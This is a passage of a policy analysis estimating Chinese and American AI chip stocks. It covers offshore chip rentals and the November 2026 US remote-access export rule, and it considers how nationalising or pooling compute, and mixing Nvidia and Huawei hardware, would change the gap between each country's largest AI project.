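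Most of that estimate therefore comes from projects whose size is uncertain. Zakaria gave a range of possible sizes for each project, including the Johor cluster and projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia. He added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. His simulation gave a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

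King approached the problem from both ends. Her upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025:

1. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million.
2. Removing the compute that American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million.
3. Sorting through the smaller buyers brings the total available for rent to about 9 million.

China could reach 9 million only if its companies rented all the cloud capacity left over after the American labs were served. King describes the 16 million in the first step as belonging to American cloud providers, but the five large ones (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave) own about 13 million. The other 3 million or so must come from buyers that Epoch AI does not identify, some of them foreign.

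Her lower bound, which she bases on reported deals and considers closer to the truth, is 670,000 H100e, near the bottom of Zakaria's range. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on press coverage of the same industry. If reporters have missed many deals with smaller cloud companies, both are too low. Zakaria calls this the least understood part of the market and says he has heard many accounts of Chinese customers approaching such companies.

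### Why a rented chip is not the same as an owned one

While its contract lasts, ByteDance can use the Johor chips for almost anything an owner could. The distance between the chips and the engineers matters little for training, because the chips mostly exchange results with one another inside the data centre. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on distant chips, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But Noah Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle than the delay.

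A company can keep benefiting from rented chips after the contract ends. If ByteDance trains a model in Johor and later loses access to the chips, it still has the model's weights and can run them on other hardware. A count of chips at one date doesn't include this lasting benefit.

ByteDance's access, however, is much less secure than ownership. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute for five to seven years, but a contract can't protect them from a change in American law. The United States can stop sales of new chips to China, but it can't easily take away chips that are already there, even smuggled ones. It can only make them harder to maintain, since Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips.

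Before the United States acted, China's dependence on foreign chips was also an argument for letting the rentals continue. Noah Tan writes that Washington could cut off access only once. As long as China depended on foreign chips, the United States could use the threat of a cut-off in negotiations or save it until Chinese AI became more dangerous. American intelligence agencies could also learn about Chinese developers from how those developers used American cloud companies. An early cut-off would give up these advantages, encourage China to make more of its own chips, and invite retaliation. In 2025 China answered an earlier expansion of export controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

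Supporters of a cut-off thought it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let Chinese companies rent its computing power. They also argued that the rentals weakened America's bargaining position, since China has less reason to make concessions for H200s if its companies can rent something better in Malaysia. The two sides agreed that the United States had leverage but disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink over time. Chinese chip production was already rising and Beijing was telling its companies to buy domestic hardware, which suggests that waiting would have reduced American leverage.

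### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States brought most large rentals abroad under its export controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

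A significant amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

The Johor cluster in the example is about 130 times over the threshold, and INF Tech's much smaller cluster in Indonesia is over it too. A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places, but it would have to keep the clusters separate, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share work (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Separate small clusters could still answer users' questions, but they'd be poorly suited to training a large model.

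The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

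The rule considers where chips are located, who owns them and who uses them. Oracle can send chips to Johor without a destination licence because it is American, but it needs a licence if those chips will serve ByteDance above the threshold, because ByteDance is Chinese. A Malaysian cloud company needs one even if all its customers are Malaysian. This makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to expand in Malaysia, so the rule could increase the share of chips that American companies own while reducing the share that Chinese companies use.

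The rule still has two gaps. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products people see online. This matters greatly for ByteDance, whose apps depend on them. The rule also concerns exports, so it seems not to apply to data centres inside the United States. Noah Tan had pointed out in May that BIS has little power over chips that American companies install at home, and that restricting only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over rentals in both places.

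By early December the rule had mainly affected plans and financing, because the 90 days for existing services had not ended. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba told investors the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. No cancellations had been reported. If all $7.8 billion went on servers at the price per H100e in the Supermicro smuggling case, it would buy about 440,000 H100e, more than 40% of Zakaria's estimate for all of China's rented compute.

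Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that the three companies are also moving money from Nvidia to Chinese chips, as opponents of cloud controls had predicted. But a larger budget doesn't produce more chips when memory is scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output for 2026 to be about 880,000 H100e, so replacing a million rented H100e would take more than a year of that production, which Chinese companies were already buying.

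### Lead ratios under each rule

The table compares the two countries at the end of 2025. The American figure for ownership is the 15.6 million H100e that Epoch AI assigns to seven large companies. The Chinese figures use ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports (460,000), Chinese-made chips (904,000) and rented chips (1.03 million), together with Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips (660,000). For the last row, the calculation moves the rented chips from the American total to the Chinese one:

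(15.6 − 1.03) ÷ (0.46 + 0.90 + 0.66 + 1.03) ≈ 4.8

| Chips counted | United States, million H100e | China, million H100e | Lead ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by its companies | 19.3 | 0.9 | 21 | 18–34 |
| Owned by its companies, without smuggled chips | 15.6 | 1.4 | 11 | 10–15 |
| Owned by its companies, with smuggled chips | 15.6 | 2.0 | 8 | 5–10 |
| On its soil | 72% of world total | about 10% of world total | 7 | not estimated |
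| Available to its companies, with rented chips moved | 14.6 | 3.1 | 5 | 3–6 |

The ranges are based on the published 90% ranges for the Chinese figures and on the assumption that errors in different sources are independent. They would be wider if the estimates all erred in the same direction. They don't include uncertainty in the American total, which is probably too low because some of the roughly 3 million H100e with unidentified owners must be American. If a quarter of those are American, the lead by ownership without smuggled chips rises from 11 to 12. Using ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling instead of Epoch AI's would raise the third row from about 8 to between 8 and 9.

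Moving every rented chip from the American side is not quite right either, because Tencent's B200s belong to a Japanese provider and were never part of the American total. The effect is small, since the last ratio would be 5.1 instead of 4.8 even if none of the rented chips had American owners.

Counting rented chips for the country that uses them has the largest proportional effect of any assumption. It reduces the American lead by 38%, from 7.7 to 4.8, while including smuggled chips reduces it by 33%. The lead also depends on how many chips are rented. With the other figures unchanged, it is between 3.6 and 5.7 across Zakaria's range for rented compute, and 5.5 at King's lower bound. At King's upper bound of 9 million, Chinese companies would have more compute than American ones, a result that no other evidence supports.

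If the new rule ended all of these rentals and American companies took over the chips, the ratio by use would return to about 8 on the 2025 figures. The Johor cluster would still be in Malaysia and Oracle would still own it, so the counts by location and ownership would not change.

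## How would nationalisation or state control change the measured gap?

If the American government nationalised OpenAI, or China merged all its labs into one, each country would still have the same number of chips within its borders and under domestic ownership. But its largest project could become much larger, because a government can pool chips that rival companies hold separately. The gap between two countries' largest projects therefore depends on how much each country pools its chips as well as on how many it has.

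### How pooling changes the ratio

A project's compute is its country's total multiplied by the project's share of that total. Dividing the leading country's largest project by the following country's gives:

ratio of largest projects = national lead ratio × (leader's top-project share ÷ follower's top-project share)

In the earlier example, the national ratio was 3.3. Country A's largest lab held 10% of A's chips and country B's largest lab held all of B's, so the formula gives 3.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, meaning that A's largest lab was about a third the size of B's.

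The ratio of compute between the two countries' top projects doubles if the leader doubles its top project's share of national compute, and halves if the follower does so instead. The ratio doesn't change if both multiply their shares by the same number. If each country puts all its compute into a single project, the ratio equals the national lead ratio.

The follower draws level when the ratio is 1. Solving for the share it has to pool gives the break-even share:

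break-even share = compute of the leader's largest project ÷ follower's national total

The break-even share doesn't depend on the leader's national total, because the leader's chips don't help it in this comparison while they are spread among companies outside its largest project. If the share is above 100%, the follower can't catch up just by pooling its chips and has to get more.

### Pooling on the figures for the end of 2025

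Epoch AI compares the nearly 300,000 H100e in its list of alleged diversions with the compute that China bought legally or made itself, and finds that the diverted chips equal about a quarter of it. That implies about 1.2 million H100e of legal and Chinese-made chips. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 for smuggling brings the total inside China to about 1.86 million. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the time, so the break-even share is:

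1.74 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 94%

China would have had to put almost every AI chip in the country into one project to match OpenAI. The seven largest American owners had 15.6 million H100e, 8.4 times the Chinese total, and OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 11% of those seven owners' chips. OpenAI's compute was therefore about 0.9 times the Chinese total (8.4 × 0.11), so a project that pooled all of China's chips would have been slightly larger than OpenAI.

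The table applies the formula to other combinations, using Epoch AI's median estimates for the American labs.

| American project, in H100e | China pools 10% | China pools 50% | China pools 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone (1.74 million) | 9.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind (3.33 million) | 18 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (4.52 million) | 24 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| All five leading labs (6.13 million) | 33 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
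| All chips of the seven largest owners (15.6 million) | 84 | 17 | 8.4 |

The top left figure is close to the actual situation, since the largest Chinese lab probably had around 200,000 H100e. From there the ratio can fall to 0.9 or rise to 84 without either country gaining a chip. If China pooled everything, the United States could restore a lead of almost 2 to 1 by combining only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or about 3 to 1 by combining all five labs.

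The largest lab in each country starts with roughly a tenth of that country's chips. If both countries pooled all their chips, the ratio would therefore fall just from 9.4 to 8.4. The gap would change much more while only one government had pooled its chips.

The estimates for the labs count running chips, while the Chinese total counts sold chips, so adjusting for the difference favours the United States. A delay of one quarter between sale and use would imply that 80% of the world's chips were running. If the same share applied to China, it had 1.49 million working H100e. OpenAI alone would then have had 17% more computing power than China, and the five labs together would have had about four times as much as China with all its chips pooled. The bottom row of the table compares chips sold in both countries, so it wouldn't change if the delay was the same in each.

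### How firm is the 94%?

Both numbers in the break-even share are uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Share of its chips China would have to pool |
|---|---|
| Central estimates | 94% |
| China has 1.6 million H100e, the official total | 109% |
| China has 2.0 million, from ChinaTalk's count with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 87% |
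| Smuggling at the bottom of Epoch AI's range (290,000) | 117% |
| Smuggling at the top of the range (1.6 million) | 62% |
| OpenAI at the bottom of its range (1.25 million) | 67% |
| OpenAI at the top of its range (2.19 million) | 118% |
| Only 80% of China's chips are running | 117% |
| China also pools the chips it rents abroad | 60% |
| China matches only OpenAI's research compute | 47% |

If the errors in the smuggling and OpenAI estimates are independent, the break-even share probably lies between about 55% and 130%. Google DeepMind may also have had more compute than OpenAI. The larger of two uncertain numbers tends to be higher than either median, so the top American lab probably had closer to 1.9 million H100e, about as much as all of China.

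The 60% figure overstates the compute a Chinese state project could use, because it adds ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.03 million rented H100e to the chips inside China. Beijing can order Alibaba to hand over servers in Inner Mongolia, but it can't requisition Oracle's servers in Malaysia, and the American rule of November 2026 also restricts most large rentals.

Epoch AI estimates that only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. A state project without customers could put all of its chips into research, so it would need only about 870,000 H100 equivalents to match OpenAI's research compute. China could have reached that by pooling a little under half of its chips, although the government would still have had to find chips for the country's other AI services.

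OpenAI's rough equality with China was also temporary. China's official total rose by about 0.4 million H100e a quarter during 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 3 million by the end of the year. If OpenAI gets the 5 gigawatts that some forecasters expect, it will have at least 4.5 million. The break-even share will then be about 150%, so pooling would reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

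### What forecasters expected in 2025

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used the same reasoning in *Why America Wins* (2025) to forecast a modest American lead. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and export controls had raised their compute costs by an estimated 60%.

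No single project had a large share of either country's chips. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the forecast, China would start to concentrate its chips in 2026 and eventually put 10% of the world total, out of its 15%, into one national project. The largest American project would have 15 to 20% of the world's chips by 2026 or 2027, so the American lead would be a factor of 1.5 to 2. This is smaller than the national ratio of 5 because China would pool 67% of its chips, while the largest American project would have only 20 to 27% of its country's.

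The group considered these assumptions favourable to China. They included weak enforcement of export controls, near-complete pooling of compute in China by 2027 and hardly any in the United States. In its more detailed AI 2027 compute forecast, the group expected China to devote 90% of its compute to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The Chinese effort's share of the world's compute would rise from about 2% to 12% by the end of 2027, while the leading American company's share would rise from 5% to 20%. The American company would then have about 1.7 times as much compute as the Chinese effort.

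Some of these numbers have been fairly accurate. The forecast for the world's stock at the end of 2025 was 18 million H100e, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. The forecast share for the leading company around that time was 9% of the world's compute, and OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was 8.7% of all chips sold.

The estimate for China in *Why America Wins* looks too high by most later counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, and 8 to 9% with them. Customs and production data suggest that about 10% was located in China. Europe 2031 puts the share at about 11% by power draw and projects that it will reach 15% only by 2031. A figure near 15% for 2025 requires counting rented chips as well, as ChinaTalk does in its total of 2.8 million H100e, which is 14% of the world's compute. The estimate had some support when it appeared,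 because the list of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues gave the same split.

A lower Chinese share changes the forecast ratio only slightly. If China had pooled two-thirds of its 1.86 million H100e at the end of 2025, its project would have had 6.2% of the world's compute, compared with OpenAI's 8.7%. OpenAI would have had 1.4 times as much compute as the Chinese project, just below the forecast range. China had fewer chips than the forecasters thought, but the top American lab was also still well short of the 15 to 20% share they expected it to have by 2026 or 2027.

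The scenario goes further and has both governments step in. In its first half, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, when it has about 12% of the world's AI compute. A group led by "DeepCent", a fictional Chinese company, soon uses almost half of this compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group therefore starts with about 6% of the world's compute, and its share rises as the new chips arrive.

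In one of the two endings of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the American government responds late in 2027. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing "OpenBrain", the fictional American leader, and to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70% in total, but the remaining 20 points are in small clusters, run critical services or are otherwise too hard to gather and secure. The AI Futures Project says the takeover gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, which implies that DeepCent has about 10% of the world total and that OpenBrain's lead before the takeover was only 2 to 1.

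This consolidation works because the rival companies accept it. Their leaders don't sue, they take token payments for the compute, and they get positions in the merged organisation. The group doesn't recommend this ending.

By December 2026, China had not carried out anything like the takeover that the scenario describes for mid-2026. Its share of the world's compute had also fallen, to about 6.5% in September, according to official Chinese figures.

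In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the American government could achieve if it combined consolidation with heavy spending. Matching the Apollo programme's peak share of American GDP, 0.8%, would cost about $244 billion a year. They calculated that three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. When they instead extrapolated Nvidia's American sales, they got 27 million H100e and a run of 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29, is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

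They estimated that consolidation without extra money would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring the growth in training forward by about a year. This implies that the largest American project had 20 to 25% of the country's compute. Based on figures for the end of 2025, pooling the five leading labs would give a project 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, and pooling all the chips of the seven largest owners would give it nine times as much.

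If American companies still owned 78% of the world's stock of chips in September 2026, they had about 31 million H100e, already more than the 27 million Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. Those chips are still divided among competing companies.

### Which forms of state control move chips?

Governments have shown more interest in weaker forms of state control than in nationalisation. The table lists how each form would affect a country's largest project.

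| Form of control | What the government gains | Effect on the largest project's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or early access | A say over a model's release | None directly |
| Part-ownership | Shares and perhaps votes | None, unless the lab buys chips with the money |
| Priority orders | First claim on a supplier's capacity | Can redirect rented chips while the order lasts |
| State computing network | Power to assign work to connected machines | Limited to the capacity that members connect |
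| Requisition | The chips themselves, or their use | Direct increase |
| Nationalising a lab that rents | Staff, models and contracts | None, and a loss if suppliers leave |
| Nationalising a company that owns data centres | The chips as well | Large increase |

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Developers that take part keep all their chips, but control over a release can change how those chips are used. Earlier in the year, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to 120. Its main reason was security, but officials also worried that Anthropic would have too little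 compute left to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Limiting the number of customers leaves more of a lab's compute for research or for the government without changing the total.

China has gone further with part-ownership, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe DeepSeek as partially state-owned, with a valuation that depends partly on expected state support. Its first outside funding round closed in June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to The Information. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that it strengthened his control.

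AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reported, based on a stock-exchange filing, that one fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan. At that price, a state fund that invested a billion yuan would own less than 0.3%. Such a stake might give the state more influence than the percentage suggests, but it doesn't entitle the state to move DeepSeek's chips to another project or other companies' chips to DeepSeek.

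The money can matter more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later funding round of nearly $16 billion. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro smuggling case, $16 billion would buy about 900,000 H100e, roughly Huawei's entire output for 2026. DeepSeek can't buy that many, because other Chinese companies want the same scarce chips. Any chips it outbids them for would raise its share of China's compute without raising the national total, so state funding can gradually concentrate chips in one lab through the market.

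Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments in China are also seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership can put off foreign customers and regulators. In the United States, officials have discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and Transformer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of giving the government shares voluntarily. A stake in OpenAI would bring the government few chips, because OpenAI owns few.

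The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president issue priority orders, which require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government doesn't have to buy the company or its equipment. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar priority system to get its supplies.

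The effect on compute depends on who receives the order. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of its Claude models and threatened to invoke the act if it refused, Platformer reported. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a model, so a Pentagon win would not have given any project more chips. An order to Amazon or Microsoft to serve one lab before all other customers could give that lab the use of hundreds of thousands of chips, which the cloud company would still own.

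Nobody has tested whether the act allows an order on that scale. A cloud company could argue that building one lab's commercial models isn't national defence, and customers who lost capacity would have reason to object. The government might also want the compute for something other than the largest project. In a letter about strategic compute, OpenAI argued that defending the United States against AI-assisted cyberattacks requires secure compute as well as the strongest models. If the government reserved chips for that purpose, fewer would be left for training.

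China has been building a system that could pool chips without changing who owns them. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the German think tank MERICS, describes a national computing network that China's economic planning agency launched in 2021. One part of it, C2NET, connects AI data centres and supercomputers that contain different kinds of chips. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab leads C2NET with Huawei, and the lab's director expects people to buy computing power much as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from.

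Some Chinese scientists want the state to go further. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and government adviser, complaining that competition among a hundred models had spread computing resources too thinly. He called for state-led teams like those that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. But companies are reluctant to share resources with their competitors, and the head of the National Data Administration warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

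At the end of 2025, China's national system could assign work to 96,000 petaFLOP/s of compute, which equals about 97,000 H100e, or 6% of the country's official total. Beijing would have had to expand the system roughly 18-fold to give one project as much compute as OpenAI had. That is slightly more than the official total for the whole country, which was about 16 or 17 times the system's capacity.

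A government can also requisition chips or the right to use them. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. An American president has less freedom. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised him to do so. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Compensating the seven largest American owners for their 15.6 million H100e would cost about $277 billion, at the roughly $17,700 per H100e implied by the Supermicro case. That is more than a year of spending at the level of the Apollo programme.

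None of the government actions in 2026 described here moved a large number of chips from one lab to another, but a private contract did. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, which gave Anthropic the use of about 280,000 H100e, almost three times the capacity that China's national network could assign work to at the end of 2025.

### Taking over a lab without its chips

Nationalising OpenAI would give the government its researchers, model weights, code and customers, but hardly any of the 1.74 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google.

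| Company | Compute its lab used, million H100e | Compute the company owned, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | very little |
| Google | 1.58 | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | very little |
| Meta | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The government would want to keep the labs' cloud contracts. If it bought a lab's shares, the lab's contracts would normally stay in force, unless they allowed the supplier to leave after a change of owner. If the government took only the staff and the models, it would have to negotiate new contracts or force the suppliers to continue. Either way, it would have to pay rent for the chips, and suppliers with short notice periods, such as SpaceX, could still withdraw them.

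A badly planned takeover could shrink the largest American project. If OpenAI had lost all its rented chips at the end of 2025 and those chips had been split among many customers, Google DeepMind would have been the largest lab, with 1.58 million H100e. China would then have had to pool 85% of its chips to match the largest lab, instead of 94%.

Cloud companies are a better target than AI labs for a government that wants chips. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the US government would need the cooperation of only these five companies to direct most of the country's compute. It could use priority orders or purchase contracts without taking ownership. Taking over Google would give it both a frontier lab and about 5 million H100e, though many of those chips are used for Google's cloud customers or to select advertisements.

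The formula treats national totals as fixed, which becomes less realistic the longer a takeover lasts. The president's advisers in AI 2027 warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", because private companies pay for most new chips in the hope of profit. Suppose the American stock of compute would grow 2.5-fold each year under private investment but only 2-fold under state control. Pooling the five labs' compute immediately makes the largest project 3.5 times as big, and slower growth would take more than five years to cancel that gain. A government that expected the decisive period of AI development to be short might accept the slower growth. Berg and Ho leave the risk of a slowdown out of their estimate by assuming ample investment and political support.

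If the Chinese government took over ByteDance or Alibaba, it would also gain the company's data centres. But Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad. Open state control could make American officials less willing to license those rentals. On the 2025 figures, losing all rented compute would have cut the total available to Chinese companies from about 2.9 million H100e to 1.86 million. To match OpenAI's compute, a project would have needed 60% of the larger total, or 94% of the chips inside China.

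## Could a state use all of a country's chips for one project?

The pooling ratios assume that a government that takes control of 1.86 million H100e gets a project with 1.86 million H100e. In practice it would get much less, because some chips run services that the government would want to keep, Nvidia and Huawei chips are hard to use together, and chips in distant cities exchange data too slowly for some kinds of work. On plausible assumptions, a Chinese state project at the end of 2025 could have used about 0.7 million H100e, or 39% of the country's compute.

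### Chips that already have work

ChinaTalk's demand estimate breaks down what inference chips in China do. The table gives the average amount of compute in use.

| Work | H100e in constant use |
|---|---|
| Business use | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military-related and industrial systems | 45,000 |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 |
| Casual chatbot users | 1,000 |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 |
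| Total | 237,000 |

Companies need more chips than these averages suggest, because demand falls at night and they keep spare capacity for busy hours. At ChinaTalk's 55% utilisation, the services need about 431,000 H100e. A state project could take over the 128,000 H100e used for training, since the project would replace the labs that use them. If the government left the inference chips alone, about 1.4 million of the 1.86 million H100e would remain for the project.

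Closing services would free few chips. Shutting down every recommendation system in China would free about 55,000 H100e (30,000 ÷ 0.55), or 3% of the total. Much of that work runs on specialised chips that would be of little use for training. Surveillance and military systems use more chips, but the government would probably want to keep them.

Most of the remaining 1.4 million H100e has no identified use, but ChinaTalk's assumption that 80% of China's chips are idle is only a judgement. Some companies are short of chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on M4, a model released by the company in December 2026.

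Chips may be idle elsewhere even though MiniMax has a shortage. They may be waiting for installation, too weak for training, or in a local data centre that few companies use. MERICS reported that more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and warned that bureaucratic infighting could make the investment fragmented and wasteful. If many chips are idle, a state project could use them without taking compute from anyone.

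The spare capacity may shrink as people use AI more. ChinaTalk modelled Chinese inference growing two, five and ten times during 2026. At the same 55% utilisation, a doubling would require 862,000 H100e, and a fivefold increase would require 2.2 million, which is more than all the chips inside China at the end of 2025. The number of tokens that AI models process worldwide has been growing about fivefold a year, but the number of chips needed grows more slowly because models come to need less compute per token. Yan said that M4 had become 55 times more efficient in two months.

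### Why different chips are hard to combine

In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a step and exchange results with the others. The next step starts only when all of them have finished, so a slow chip holds up the fast ones. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the usual arrangement as a fixed pool of identical chips in one place, connected by a purpose-built network.

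Nvidia and Huawei chips also exchange data through different software libraries, called NCCL and HCCL respectively. Standard training programs can use either library, but *HetCCL* (2026) explains that they can't run across a cluster containing both kinds of chip because the libraries are incompatible. Engineers can write a common layer on top, but the same calculation can then give slightly different results on different makers' chips. *H2* (2025) describes this problem from work with more than 1,000 chips of several makes. The chips arrange numbers differently and add them in a different order, which can change the result because computers round.

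Rated speeds are a poor guide to how a mixed cluster will perform. *MemX* (2026) compares two chips from different makers, X and Y. X's rated speed is 1.17 times Y's, but X is about 1.9 times as fast in training, partly because its software is more mature. Suppose a model has 32 equal layers. For both chips to finish at the same time, X would have to run 21 layers and Y 11. But X has less memory and can hold only eight, so Y has to run the other 24.

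If Y needs one second per layer, the ideal split takes 11 seconds and the split that fits in memory takes 24. Two Y chips with 16 layers each would take 16 seconds. Replacing one Y chip with the faster X therefore makes the pair slower, unless engineers find a way to save memory.

Better planning can recover some of the loss. *HARP* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mixed clusters 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the best existing software did. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let the two makers' chips pass data directly to each other, and its mixed system reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia one. But the models had only seven to eight billion parameters (the individual weights), while the largest Chinese models have more than a trillion.

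### How well Huawei chips train models

A state could avoid mixing chips by running separate jobs on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The value of its Huawei chips would then depend on how well they work by themselves.

An Ascend 910C has 76% of the peak speed of an H100. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which its actual performance was about 60% of an H100's, roughly four-fifths of what its peak speed implies. Developers also complain that Huawei's software is badly documented and crashes often, and Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them adapt their programs.

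In mid-June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pretraining, the main stage of training, on domestic chips. Two weeks later Meituan, a food delivery company, released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model pretrained on domestic chips. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to be restarted from an earlier version of the model. Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) noted that the company used Huawei's HCCL software.

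杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives enough detail to estimate how hard the chips worked. Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 and processed more than a trillion tokens a day. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 67 trillion operations per second per chip

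An H100 would do 148 to 346 trillion operations per second at the 15 to 35% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for training. Each of Meituan's chips therefore did between a fifth and a half as much useful work. They ran at about 9% of their peak speed if they were 910Cs, or about 18% if they were older 910Bs. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out some operations and assumes that all 50,000 chips were used for the training run.

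Other runs on Huawei chips have been more efficient. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei researchers reported using 30% of the peak speed of about 6,000 Ascend chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a lower percentage on Nvidia B300s, 21%, or 18% including slow restarts. But a B300 is so fast that 21% of its peak is about 470 trillion operations per second, seven times what Meituan got from each chip.

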